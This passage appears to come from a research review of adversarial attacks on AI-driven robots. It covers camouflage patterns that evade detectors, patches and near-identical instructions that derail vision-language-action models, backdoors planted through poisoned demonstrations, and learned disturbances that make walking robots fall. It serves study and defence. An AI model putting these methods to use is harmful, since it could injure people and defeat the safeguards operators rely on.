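Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the attacker compares patterns by their average score from ten viewpoints. One pattern lowers a man's score to 0 from straight ahead but leaves it at 0.9 from the other nine viewpoints, an average of 0.81. A second lowers it to 0.4 from every viewpoint, which hides him completely, and ranking by average correctly places it above the first. But a third pattern, which scores 0.3 from nine viewpoints and 0.9 from the tenth, ranks higher still with an average of 0.36, even though a robot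 walking around the man may well reach the viewpoint where it fails.

Simulated variety can help a great deal. When Yan and colleagues varied the apparent size of the person during optimisation, success against one detector in simulation rose from 59 to 93 per cent. The value of simulated weather is less clear. In Woo and Lee's tests, patterns optimised with fog, rain and snow lowered detection accuracy more than patterns optimised without them in all three placements. For patches on both sides of a car, accuracy fell from 56 to 6 per cent with simulated weather and to 11 per cent without. Woo and Lee conclude that simulated weather doesn't help, because those patterns reduced the detector's confidence by less, but an attacker who cares about whether the robot finds the car might reasonably disagree.

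### Tests on people and vehicles

Most physical tests involve hiding, and they measure it in different ways. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), Zhu, Zeng and colleagues made clothes that interfere with ordinary and thermal cameras at the same time. Five volunteers were photographed indoors and outdoors at different times of day, producing 5,220 pairs of images, including some of comparison clothing. Woo and Lee report tests with printed patches on and around real cars, filmed from a ten-storey height and from a drone. Their results table cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements probably predate Woo and Lee's study.

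| Study and target | Camera position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, people in optimised clothes | 2–15 m away, all sides | Missed in 61–79% of images, depending on the detector |
| Zhu and colleagues, people in ordinary clothes | 2–15 m away, all sides | Missed in 9–20% of images |
| Woo and Lee, car with a patch on its roof | About 40 m up | Confidence at 20–34% of normal |
| Woo and Lee, car with patches around it | About 40 m up | Confidence at 43–75% of normal |
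| Woo and Lee, car with a patch on its roof | Drone about 60 m up | Confidence at 21–75% of normal |

A patch hides a car only if it lowers the car's score below the detector's threshold. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, a cut to 34 per cent of the normal score brings it down to 0.31 and the detector misses it. A cut to 75 per cent brings it down to 0.67 and the detector still finds it. The patches at 60 metres would therefore have hidden only some of the cars.

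Both studies also show that attacks can work less well in reality than in simulation. Zhu and colleagues' clothes succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time in simulation but 71 per cent in reality. In Woo and Lee's simulations, patches around the car reduced the detector's confidence most, but on real cars the roof patch worked better, probably because it stayed aligned with the vehicle as the view changed.

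Clothing has an advantage over a single patch because it covers the wearer from every side. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that, in 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, a printed patch worked best from straight ahead and less well from 30 degrees to either side. In *AdvTiles* (2026), Wang, Long and colleagues, several of them from the Chinese Academy of Military Science, optimised a whole outfit that looks like conventional camouflage. It evaded detectors 86 per cent of the time on average in simulation, and they report that the finished clothes also worked in physical tests at various distances and angles.

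Yan and colleagues also chose military colours and filmed a person in the finished clothes from a drone. They based their claim that the pattern blends into its surroundings on a colour-similarity score, which rose from 64 to 75 per cent, not on tests with human observers.

These tests used recordings from phones, drones and fixed positions, not from a humanoid's cameras. They show that the detector can fail, but not how a robot would respond. Patches that directly steer a robot's movements are a separate problem.

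### RAND's doubts about attacks in the field

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study for the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined whether such methods would work in a war. They imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable asset from American cameras, imaging radar and communications intercepts. They left decoys and false alarms for later work, so their conclusions cover only one of the three errors.

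The first camera tests examined how much an attacker needs to know. A simple network's accuracy at classifying small pictures fell from 73 per cent to 8 per cent when the attacker had the network's parameters, and to 18 per cent when the attacker had neither its design nor its training data. These attacks altered the digital pictures directly.

Zhang and colleagues attached adversarial patches to a Jeep, drove it through scrub and desert, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 120 metres. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the three detectors tested. Patches that reduced detection to almost zero in digital tests stopped working above about 30 metres, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. They estimated that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work against aircraft that watch from much further away.

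They also argued that video gives the defender many chances to detect a vehicle. If a patch hides the vehicle in 99 per cent of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the software should still find it about once every 3.3 seconds.

Simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles reduced a radar detector's accuracy score from 57 to 32 per cent. Retraining the detector with examples of the trick raised the score to 56 per cent. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, which could attract attention to the vehicle.

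In the communications case, software that identified speakers was right 82 per cent of the time with clean recordings, 70 per cent with noise optimised as an attack, 56 per cent with ordinary static and 32 per cent with a reduced sampling rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the optimised noise was designed to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. Still, an enemy who gets better results from static has little reason to use a more sophisticated attack.

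The conclusion was that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the US military than academic research implied, because they required too much knowledge, worked in too few conditions and often had cheaper alternatives. Some of these reasons are more valid today than others.

The distance problem still holds for reconnaissance from high altitude, although the 60-metre results in Woo and Lee's study suggest that 30 metres is not a general limit. It matters much less for a humanoid in a building, which has to come close to do its job. With a camera 640 pixels wide and a 70-degree field of view, a marking 40 centimetres across would cover about 37 pixels at 5 metres but only 6 at 30 metres. A small patch can work at the closer range.

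Zhang and colleagues also expected a combination of sensors to defeat most attacks because, they wrote, attacks at the time were limited to one type of sensor. Zhu and colleagues' clothing weakens that argument for ordinary and thermal cameras, but not for radar or lidar, because a printed pattern leaves the wearer's shape unchanged.

The need for inside knowledge seems to be a weaker protection than the study's conclusion implies. In the study itself, knowing nothing about the network reduced the attack's effectiveness by only ten percentage points. Results vary much more when an attack optimised against one modern detector is used on another. In simulation, clothing that Yan and colleagues optimised against the YOLOv8 detector evaded it 67 per cent of the time, but evaded the related YOLOv9 only 14 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues largely overcame this problem by optimising a pattern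 against several kinds of detector together. Also in simulation, the pattern evaded four other detectors between 76 and 99 per cent of the time. A private military detector might resist such attacks better, but secrecy alone seems an unreliable defence.

The argument about video assumes, as Zhang and colleagues state in a note, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. Zhu and colleagues' clothing hides its wearer in 71 per cent of frames on average. If those errors were uncorrelated, a robot that checked ten frames a second would have a 3 per cent chance of missing the wearer for a whole second. But consecutive frames show him from nearly the same angle and in nearly the same light, so the detector will tend to miss him in all of them or in none. A man who stands still in a well-chosen spot could stay hidden for much longer, at least until the robot's own movement changes the view.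 Success rates averaged over frames don't measure how long he would stay hidden.

The argument about retraining is probably the strongest. Once defenders have found a pattern, they can add it to the training data, and the enemy has to make another. But the defenders have to find it first, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a missed object is hard to notice.

### Cheaper ways to hide or mislead

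An optimised pattern is one way to hide an object, alongside nets, smoke, walls and darkness. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), from the Dutch research institute TNO and the Dutch defence ministry, called patches a realistic alternative to nets for large assets such as aircraft, which are difficult to cover. A patch could hide the whole object from software while covering only a small part of it. Van Etten's *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) objected that these patches had been tested only in simulation, not on real aircraft.

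He also found that patches can reveal the vehicles they are meant to hide. He digitally added 24 patterns to vehicles in drone photographs and trained a second detector to find the patterns. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, the original detector scored 0.55 on bare vehicles and 0.38 on patched ones, while the patch detector scored 0.68. Larger, more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to find. However, the patch detector, which was trained on ten other patterns, missed two black-and-white ones almost entirely. Such a defence may therefore work only against patterns similar to those in its training data.

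*Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that patterns with practical constraints were easier to apply to vehicles but less effective than unrestricted ones.

An unusual pattern on clothing does not necessarily deceive recognition software. In Zhu and colleagues' physical tests, clothes with a random pattern did no better than ordinary ones. In Woo and Lee's simulations, however, a random patch on a vehicle's roof reduced detection accuracy from 56 to 20 per cent, and an optimised one reduced it to 6. Most of the reduction came from covering the roof with something unfamiliar, which an enemy could do with a painted sheet. A soldier can also avoid a robot by standing behind a door, which hides them from the robot's operator and from every sensor that needs a line of sight.

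Decoys may be the better choice for an enemy who wants to waste a robot's time. Zhang and colleagues did not test decoys, but they expected large numbers of false detections to tie up the people who had to check them. They also pointed out that every decoy gives the defender a new training example. An enemy who knows nothing about the software can still deceive several sensors with a decoy of the right shape. In Sato and colleagues' lidar tests, the self-driving vehicle normally stopped for an inflatable car. This was the correct response to an obstacle, but an enemy could exploit it to halt a vehicle.

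Unusual movements and simple disguises can also defeat recognition software. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach a detection system that engineers had trained on Marines walking around. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight. This is an anecdote, not a measured experiment, and the system's training seems to have been narrow. Training it on pictures of somersaulting Marines would probably have fixed that particular gap, but the engineers would have had to anticipate the tactic.

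## Attacks on models that turn images and instructions into movement

When a robot uses separate software to recognise objects and to plan its movements, a false label has to pass through the planner before it causes harm, and engineers can put checks between the two. A vision-language-action (VLA) model does both jobs in one network, which leaves no place for those checks. A pattern on a wall can therefore change where the robot's hand goes without producing a wrong label that an operator might notice.

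### How a disturbance spreads through the model

Most VLA models have three parts, which Li and colleagues call the visual encoder, the language backbone and the action decoder. The visual encoder cuts the picture into small tiles and turns each tile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the tile shows. OpenVLA, a free 2024 model that researchers attack more than any other, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 tiles. The model also turns the words of the instruction into embeddings.

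The language model combines the two sets of embeddings through attention, which sets how much each tile contributes to the processing of each word. In "put the bowl on the plate", the word "bowl" should draw mainly on the tiles that show the bowl. The action decoder then turns the result into a movement, which for a robot arm is usually seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Some decoders pick each number from a fixed list, much as a language model picks its next word. Some calculate all the numbers at once, and others start from random numbers and refine them in several passes.

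An adversarial patch enters through the image encoder. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels, a common size in these studies, covers 5 per cent of OpenVLA's image and touches between 16 and 25 of the 256 tiles. It can also change the embeddings of the other tiles, because the encoder also uses attention and each tile's embedding depends partly on the others. In the language model, the patch can then draw attention away from real objects, such as the bowl or the plate, because the attention weights for each word add up to 1 and more weight on the patch leaves less for the rest of the scene.

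Many VLA models output a short batch of movements, called an action chunk, at each pass. The robot doesn't use a new image until the chunk ends, so if a chunk lasts half a second, a patch that appears only in the frame used to compute it can spoil the robot's movements for the whole half-second. A patch that appears and disappears between two such frames has no effect.

Errors also carry over from one chunk to the next, because a wrong movement changes what the camera sees. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, set a limit on how fast such errors can grow:

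*d*(*k* + 1) ≤ α *d*(*k*) + *L* *e*(*k*)

Here *d*(*k*) is the robot's distance from a reference path at decision *k*, and *e*(*k*) is the error in its movement at that decision. *L* converts an error in movement into a shift in position, and α is the largest factor by which an existing deviation can multiply before the next decision. Puthumanaillam and colleagues use a path to the attacker's goal as the reference, but the inequality applies equally to the robot's normal path.

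If a patch shifts the hand by 1 centimetre and then disappears, at most 0.35 centimetres of the deviation remains ten decisions later when α is 0.9. When α is 1.1, the deviation can grow to 2.6 centimetres. At that same α, a patch that stays in view and adds another centimetre at every decision can move the hand up to 16 centimetres off course in ten decisions. VLA models probably recover badly from large deviations, because most learn by imitating demonstrations that rarely show a robot already off course.

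### Failing, freezing and steering

An attacker may want the robot to fail at its task, stop moving or make a particular movement. Failure is the easiest to cause, because almost any large error is enough. The attacker looks for a patch that pushes the model's output as far as possible from the correct movement, or one that scrambles the embeddings so badly that the output no longer makes sense.

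To freeze the robot, the attacker has to push the model's output towards no movement and keep it there while the scene stays almost the same. FreezeVLA, a method from 2025, produces images that do this, but it needs white-box access. A frozen arm above a table is fairly harmless. A humanoid with a separate walking policy might keep its balance, but it would be stuck where it stood when the attack took effect, possibly in the open.

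Steering makes the robot perform a movement the attacker chooses instead of stopping it, but this still doesn't give the attacker control of the outcome. A patch that always pushes the arm to the left can knock over a bottle, but it cannot make the robot hand a box to the wrong person. The robot would have to reach, grip, carry and let go in the correct order, with a different target movement at each stage.

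Most published figures come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects on a tabletop, such as putting a bowl on a plate or opening the middle drawer of a cabinet. The arm fails a task if it does not finish within a fixed number of time steps. LIBERO has four sets of ten tasks. Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the objects, Goal varies the goal, and Long contains tasks with more stages. Some studies report failure rates and others report success rates, so the figures below are all success rates, averaged over the four sets unless stated otherwise.

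### Attacks through the image encoder

The first systematic study of patches against OpenVLA, by Taowen Wang and colleagues in 2024, assumed that the attacker had the parameters of the whole model. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, showed that the parameters of the image and language encoders are enough. Their embedding disruption patch solves

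maximise over *P*: average over *v* of α *C*(*v*, *v*′) + (1 − α) *M*(*v*, *v*′)

where *P* is the patch, *v* is a camera image, *v*′ is the same image with the patch in it, and α (unrelated to the α above) sets the balance between the two terms. *C* measures how much the patch changes the tile embeddings. It grows as each tile's new embedding becomes harder to match with the original embedding of the same tile.

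*M* measures how much the patch changes the match between tiles and words:

*M* = average over *i* and *j* of | cos(*p*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ) − cos(*p*′ᵢ, *w*ⱼ) |

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*′ᵢ are the embeddings of tile *i* without and with the patch, and *w*ⱼ is the embedding of word *j*. The similarity of two embeddings, cos, is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If the patch lowers the similarity between a tile that shows the bowl and the word "bowl" from 0.8 to 0.3, that pair contributes 0.5 to the average. A tile of bare table whose similarity to "bowl" rises from 0.1 to 0.6 also contributes 0.5.

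These formulas don't include the robot's movements. The attacker can therefore make tasks fail without knowing what kind of robot the model controls, but cannot choose what the robot does instead.

| Model | No patch | Random noise patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75% | 53% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 86% | 35% |
| π0 | 85% | 81% | 54% |

The attack raised the failure rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate version of OpenVLA, from 2.8 to 64.8 per cent. Xu and colleagues describe this as an increase of about 62.0%, but the rise is in percentage points. A relative increase of 62 per cent would have brought the failure rate to only 4.5 per cent. The success rate of π0 fell by 31 percentage points, which is 37 per cent of the tasks it normally completed.

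OpenVLA lost 21 points to random noise alone, so part of its weakness is a general difficulty with anything unfamiliar. π0 lost only 5 points to noise but 31 to the optimised patch. As in the linear example at the start, resistance to random disturbances was a poor guide to resistance to deliberate ones.

OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the additional view may have helped them. But the test somewhat favoured the attacker, because each camera received its own separately optimised patch. A printed patch on a table would appear in both views, at different sizes and angles.

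The optimised patches tended to look like robot arms. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoders rely too heavily on the appearance of the arm, which was in almost every training image. If so, more varied training images should reduce the problem. π0, whose training included wrist-camera images from the start, did resist the patches best, but the three models differ in many other ways, so this explanation is still a guess.

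Xu and colleagues also propose a defence that retrains the image encoder. The attack matters for military robots because, according to Li and colleagues, developers usually leave a pretrained image encoder unchanged or adjust it only slightly. An enemy who works out which public encoder a robot uses may therefore already have a close copy of the part this attack needs, even if the rest of the model is secret.

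### Attacks built on a different model

An enemy without any part of the real model has to build the attack on another model and rely on it transferring. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) optimised patches on OpenVLA and tested them on other models. One team member works for DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, which also supported the project.

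The researchers first compared the internal features of the model they had with those of a target model. A simple linear mapping from one to the other explained about 65 per cent of the variation. A patch that shifts the shared features in the first model should therefore shift them in the second as well. The method maximises this shift, draws the model's attention to the patch, and makes the patch's embedding resemble common action words instead of the actual instruction. The shift in features contributed most to the attack. In one set of tests, the target model's success rate was 62 per cent under the full method, 63 or 64 per cent when either of the other two parts was removed, and 86 per cent when the shift was removed.

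| Target model | No patch | Patch made with simulated images | Patch made with real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all four sets | 98% | 6% | 40% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a separate model for each set | 97% | 44% | 62% |
| π0 | 92% | 86% | 84% |

Lu and colleagues label the last column "physical", but these attempts also took place in the LIBERO simulator. The only real-world elements were the images used to make the patch and the data used to train the version of OpenVLA that processed them.

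The patches transferred well to close relatives of OpenVLA but badly to π0, which has a different design and training data. The simulated patch caused 24 additional failures in 400 attempts on π0. Xu and colleagues, who had access to π0's own encoders, cut its success rate by 31 percentage points. If a military developer only fine-tunes a popular public model, the resulting model therefore seems to keep much of the original's weakness.

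### Attacks with a limited view or only the robot's movements

Most attackers optimise a patch on images from complete tasks. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees only the beginning of a task and must then place one patch that stays there for the rest of it. Their method uses the model's attention to find an influential position for the patch. It then optimises the pattern to move attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path as sharply as possible.

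OpenVLA normally completes about three quarters of these tasks, which could last between 220 and 520 steps. Working from the first 30 frames, the new method produced a patch that cut the success rate to 19 per cent. Older methods limited to the same 30 frames left it at about 41 per cent or more. With only ten frames, the new method cut it to 41 per cent. In the Long set, the patch usually changed the direction of the arm's next movement by 30 to 60 degrees as soon as it appeared.

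The attacker needs images from the robot's own camera, records of its movements and hand positions, and access to the model's internal attention, so watching the robot from a distance isn't enough. An enemy might get the recordings from a leak like the one in the Unitree G1, but would still need a copy of the model. Optimisation also took about 50 seconds on a powerful processor, in which time a Phantom walking at full speed would cover about 85 metres. The method is therefore more useful to an enemy who can prepare for a task the robot repeats than to one who has to react as a robot approaches.

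Other researchers have tried to design the patch without using the model's parameters and to make it less conspicuous. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, use a diffusion model, a network that produces pictures by removing noise step by step. They add some noise to an ordinary picture and let the diffusion model remove it. At each step, they adjust the picture slightly towards one that makes the robot produce the target movement. The diffusion model keeps the result looking like a normal picture, so a soldier might take it for a label or a poster.

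With white-box access, the attacker uses the gradient to choose each small change to the picture. With black-box access, the attacker makes many random variations of the picture, records the movement that the robot's model outputs for each, and shifts the next version towards those that came closest to the target movement. Like other query-based attacks, the black-box method is practical only on a captured or leased robot.

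The black-box patches cut OpenVLA's success rate from 77 to 14 per cent, and the white-box patches cut it to zero. An ordinary picture of the same kind reduced it to 61 per cent and an older query-based method to 58 per cent, so the older method was barely more effective than an ordinary picture.

These figures do not establish that the attack steers the robot, although Han and colleagues present them as evidence that it does. Their table gives an "attack success rate" of 23.5 per cent with no patch present, which is the share of LIBERO tasks that OpenVLA normally fails, so the score appears to count failed tasks, whatever the robot did instead. The same table lists FreezeVLA at 95.4 per cent, and it is unclear whether this counts robots that froze or tasks that failed. The difference hardly matters for an arm on a table, but a military planner would want to know whether an enemy can stop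 a robot or choose where it goes.

### Altered instructions

A VLA model processes the instruction again each time it calculates a movement, so a small change in the text can affect the whole task. Puthumanaillam and colleagues searched for altered instructions that a person would still read as the original command, perhaps with a typing error, but that made the robot carry out a different task. In tests of nine models on LIBERO, they found such an instruction in 83 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model, typically by changing only two to five characters.

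Here the success rate does measure steering, because an attempt counted as a success only if the objects ended up where the attacker wanted them. However, the tests included only scenes in which the model could perform both tasks when asked directly. The attacker could also rehearse many times in exactly the same scene, which an enemy on a battlefield usually cannot do.

An intruder who can change the text of a command could replace it with a different one, but an operator who checks the log would probably see nothing wrong with a near-identical instruction. Puthumanaillam and colleagues found that the attack depended mainly on the word for the destination. Replacing each incoming instruction with the closest one on a list of approved commands cut the attack's success against one model from 95 to 7 per cent. An army that already uses a fixed set of orders could adopt this defence fairly easily,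 but would lose some of the flexibility that makes VLA models attractive.

### Backdoors and poisoned demonstrations

A backdoor attack takes place during training. VLA models learn from demonstrations, each of which pairs images and an instruction with a human operator's movements. Training adjusts the model to maximise the probability of those movements. An attacker can add demonstrations in which a trigger, such as a particular mug, appears in the scene and the arm does something wrong.

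Suppose a developer trains a model on 60 demonstrations of an arm putting a box on a shelf. In 57 of them there is no mug and the arm places the box correctly. In the other three there is a red mug on the table and the arm drops the box. A model that ignores the mug fits only 57 of the demonstrations, so training favours one that learns to drop the box when the mug is there, provided that the model can pick out the mug and trains for long enough. Ordinary tests miss this behaviour because nobody puts a red mug on the table.

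Such tampering is hard to spot in large shared datasets. Li and colleagues note that developers often use demonstrations from many sources, which may not have been checked. One popular collection, Open X-Embodiment, combines about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions. Li and colleagues also describe backdoors with no visible trigger, which respond to the robot's own state, such as the position of its joints. Inspecting the training images would not reveal these backdoors.

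An attacker who controls the training can do more than one who only contributes demonstrations. In *BadVLA* (2025), Xueyang Zhou and colleagues trained a backdoor into a model in two stages. They first taught the model to represent images with the trigger very differently from images without it. They then trained it to behave normally on clean images, so that its movements went wrong only when the trigger appeared. They report that the trigger worked almost every time on several benchmarks, and that the model lost little performance when the trigger was absent. In the closest military equivalent, a developer downloads a tampered model and builds on it.

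Developers nearly always train a downloaded model further on their own demonstrations, but Zhou and colleagues report that their backdoor survived this fine-tuning. This is plausible, because fine-tuning changes a model mainly where it makes mistakes. If the trigger never appears in the new demonstrations, the backdoor causes no mistakes, so fine-tuning does little to remove it. Demonstrations that pair the trigger with the correct movement would probably remove the backdoor, but the developer would have to know the trigger. The result does not show that every backdoor survives every kind of fine-tuning, and a weak one learned from a few poisoned demonstrations may well fade.

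### From a tabletop arm to a robot outdoors

There is much less evidence on patches and altered instructions from real robots than from simulation. Wang and colleagues ran OpenVLA on a ROKAE arm beneath a fixed camera and put a printed patch 18 centimetres across on the table, facing the camera. Across 50 attempts at each task, the success rate fell from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another. They compared these results only with attempts without a patch, so some of the drop may have come from having any unfamiliar object on the table. In simulation, random noise lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 21 percentage points and an ordinary picture lowered it by 16. Effects of that size would explain less than half of either drop on the real arm.

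Lu and colleagues tested three tasks on a real robot. It failed every time the patch was present, but they made too few attempts to give a reliable failure rate. Han and colleagues report that their printed patches repeatedly caused the intended behaviour on a real Franka arm. Puthumanaillam and colleagues successfully used altered instructions to attack an SO-100, a small, cheap arm.

None of these studies used a humanoid. Puthumanaillam and colleagues came closest by testing GR00T N1, a model that Nvidia designed for humanoids, but the model controlled LIBERO's simulated arm. Their attack redirected the arm in 97 per cent of eligible cases.

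LIBERO lets researchers repeat a task hundreds of times from the same starting position, with and without a patch, so they can be fairly sure that the patch caused any increase in failures. It also tests the whole process from image to finished task, whereas tests on object detectors check only the label. When a patch cuts a model's success rate from 75 per cent to zero under these conditions, it shows a real weakness in the model.

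It is much harder to say how often the same weakness would matter outdoors, partly because the share of the image that a patch covers changes with distance. In LIBERO the patch stays in view for the whole task and takes up a fixed share of the image. In Lu and colleagues' tests on OpenVLA-OFT, the success rate fell to 80 per cent when the patch covered 3 per cent of the image, 62 per cent when it covered 5 per cent and 21 per cent when it covered 10 per cent.

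For a typical camera with a 70-degree field of view, a square patch must be about 19 centimetres across to cover 5 per cent of the image from 70 centimetres away. From 5 metres it must be about 1.4 metres across, and from 10 metres about 2.7 metres. A poster 1 metre across would cover 5 per cent only when the robot was within 3.7 metres. Phantom at full speed would walk that distance in about two seconds, during which a model that runs five times a second would make some 11 decisions. The poster could probably disrupt a robot that has stopped to open a door, but it is less clear that it could disrupt one walking past.

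The view also changes far more on a humanoid, because its cameras move with its head and body. A patterned ball would avoid part of this problem, since some of the pattern would face the camera from any direction, but the robot would see a different part of it from each one.

Simulation can overstate or understate the harm an attack would do on a real robot. Lu and colleagues point out that a real robot smooths its movements, which can absorb some bad decisions. But the projected images in *Phantom Menace* did far more harm on a real arm than in simulation. A robot trained outdoors might also cope better with a strange object than models trained only on LIBERO's few tidy scenes, though not necessarily with a pattern optimised against it.

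LIBERO also gives every failure the same score, whether the arm runs out of time or throws a bowl across the room. On a military humanoid, the first failure might delay a delivery and the second might injure a soldier. The simulated arm is bolted down, so no error can make it fall, whereas a humanoid that reaches too far in the wrong direction shifts its centre of mass and may lose its balance.

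## Attacks on walking, balance and contests with an opponent

A walking robot has to correct its balance many times a second, even when something else is going wrong, and an attacker who disrupts those corrections can make it fall. The attacker can falsify the walking policy's inputs or push the robot's body. If the policy also reacts to an opponent, the opponent may be able to make the robot fall just by moving strangely.

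### How small errors add up

A swing gains height from gentle pushes if each one comes at the right moment, and a robot's body can build up sway in much the same way. A very simple model shows the effect:

*s*(*k* + 1) = −0.9 *s*(*k*) + *p*(*k*)

Here *s*(*k*) is the robot's sideways lean in degrees at the end of swing *k*, with leans to the left positive, and *p*(*k*) is the lean that the next push adds. The sign is negative because the body swings to the other side each time, and the factor is 0.9 because the walking policy removes a tenth of the sway. Suppose no push adds more than 0.5 degrees and the robot falls if it leans beyond 4.5 degrees.

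The sway from a single push dies away. A steady push in one direction never makes the robot lean more than 0.5 degrees, because the body keeps swinging back against it. Pushes in random directions produce a typical lean of about 1.1 degrees. But if every push goes the way the body is already swinging, the lean passes 4.5 degrees at the 22nd push. If the robot starts upright, 22 pushes in random directions have about a one in two million chance of producing a lean that large.

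A false tilt reading can replace a push, since the policy will lean the body to correct an error that isn't there. On a real robot, the harmful sequence of disturbances also depends on which feet are on the ground and how the policy responds to each disturbance, so it is very hard to work out by hand. Researchers instead train a second network to find it. The result is an adversarial policy, which is a behaviour of an opponent or a disturbance that has been trained to make another policy fail.

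Early attacks on policies took place in video games. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) altered the screen images that policies received while playing four Atari games, and found that an alteration designed for one policy also interfered with others trained on the same game. Researchers did not test a learned sequence of attacks on a real walking robot until later.

### The ETH Zurich study of ANYmal

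Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked two walking policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs roughly 50 kilograms. The first is a simple blind policy that uses only the robot's joint readings, its body's motion and the commanded velocity. The second also uses a map of the ground and a memory of recent steps. It had rarely failed in the field and had helped its team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American contest for robots in tunnels and caves.

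The adversary is a small network that receives the same observations as the walking policy and chooses a new disturbance 50 times a second. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions in simulation and gradually favours those that earn more reward. In slightly simplified notation, it solves

maximise over *W*: average of Σ γᵗ ( *r*(*t*) − *u*(*t*) ) − λ ‖*W*₁‖ ‖*W*₂‖ … ‖*W*ₙ‖

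The term *u*(*t*) is 1 for every time step in which the robot has not failed, so the adversary loses a point per step and scores highest by causing a quick fall. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. The term *r*(*t*) gives smaller rewards for tipping the body, shaking it and driving the joints past their torque limits. Without these, the adversary would learn slowly, because at first it never causes a fall.

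Shi and colleagues tried a more obvious design, rewarding the adversary for lowering the walking policy's own training score, but the robot stayed up. That score mostly measures how closely the robot keeps to its commanded speed and how little effort it uses. A fall scored zero, while a long, bad walk kept adding penalties, so the adversary learned to make the robot walk badly rather than fall.

The last part of the formula is the smoothness penalty. *W*₁ to *W*ₙ are the weights in the layers of the adversary's network, and ‖*W*₁‖ is the most that any output of the first layer can change when each of its inputs changes by at most 1. Multiplying the values for all the layers gives a limit on how much the whole network's output can change for the same change in its inputs. If three layers have values of 2, 3 and 1.5, the limit is 9, so the attack can't change by more than 0.09 when no reading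 changes by more than 0.01. The setting λ determines how strongly training favours a low limit.

Without the penalty, the adversary switched between its largest possible disturbances. Such an attack works in simulation, but real errors in a tilt estimate drift and rarely flip from one extreme to the other. The penalty made the false readings look much more like ordinary drift. For the attack on the competition policy, Shi and colleagues also capped the rate of change at a tenth of the maximum per time step, so a false tilt took at least a fifth of a second to grow from zero to full size. Smoothness probably also makes an attack harder to detect, since a filter that looks for sudden jumps would miss it.

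### Results on the two policies

In simulation, the robot walked across flat ground at 0.4 metres per second under the blind policy while the learned adversary pushed its body with up to 100 newtons in each horizontal direction, about the weight of a 10-kilogram load. The adversary made the robot fall every time. Shi and colleagues also ran four standard tests within the same limits, none of which caused a fall in 1,000 trials. These were a constant random push, a random push that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes in a random direction that also changed every two seconds, and a blow lasting a fifth of a second.

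A developer who saw no falls in 1,000 random trials could fairly conclude that random pushes cause a fall less than 0.3 per cent of the time, but this would give no protection against an adversary that chooses its pushes. The comparison between the adversary and the standard tests is a little uneven, because the adversary could change its force 50 times a second, whereas none of the standard tests changed its force more than once every two seconds. Some of the adversary's advantage may therefore have come from speed.

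Shi and colleagues partly addressed this objection by inviting 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the same blind policy in simulation. After learning the controls, each volunteer had five minutes with a joystick and could push the robot with up to 100 newtons on each axis and override its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded. To make the match fairer, the researchers removed the joint readings from the adversary's observations and limited the adversary to five changes a second.

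| Attacker | Average time before the robot fell | Average speed of roll during the fall |
|---|---|---|
| First successful volunteer | 4.0 s | 1.77 rad/s |
| Second successful volunteer | 5.8 s | 1.53 rad/s |
| Third successful volunteer | 11.5 s | 2.80 rad/s |
| Learned adversary | 1.38 s | 5.04 rad/s |

The adversary made five changes a second and needed only about seven to make the robot fall. The volunteers might have improved with a few days' practice, and the adversary had already trained at length against this policy. But the blind policy, which had no random pushes in its training, was an easy target, and 97 people who knew about robots still couldn't make it fall. Testing by hand is therefore a poor way to find out whether someone with a computer could knock a robot over.

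The competition policy was harder to attack. Shi and colleagues let the attack shift the robot's estimated tilt and heading by up to 3 degrees, change its commanded velocity by up to 0.5 metres per second and its commanded turn rate by up to 0.5 radians per second, and apply forces of up to 15 newtons to its feet. They could apply the forces only in simulation, so the test on the real robot used false orientation readings and altered commands.

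On a flat floor, this combination made the real ANYmal lose its balance, as it had in simulation. The researchers stopped the test just before the robot hit the ground, to avoid damaging it. When they scaled the orientation errors down to 2 degrees, the robot kept walking both in simulation and in the real test. They report only whether the attack succeeded, not how often, so it is unclear how reliably it works at 3 degrees or how sharp the boundary is between errors that make the robot fall and errors it can tolerate.

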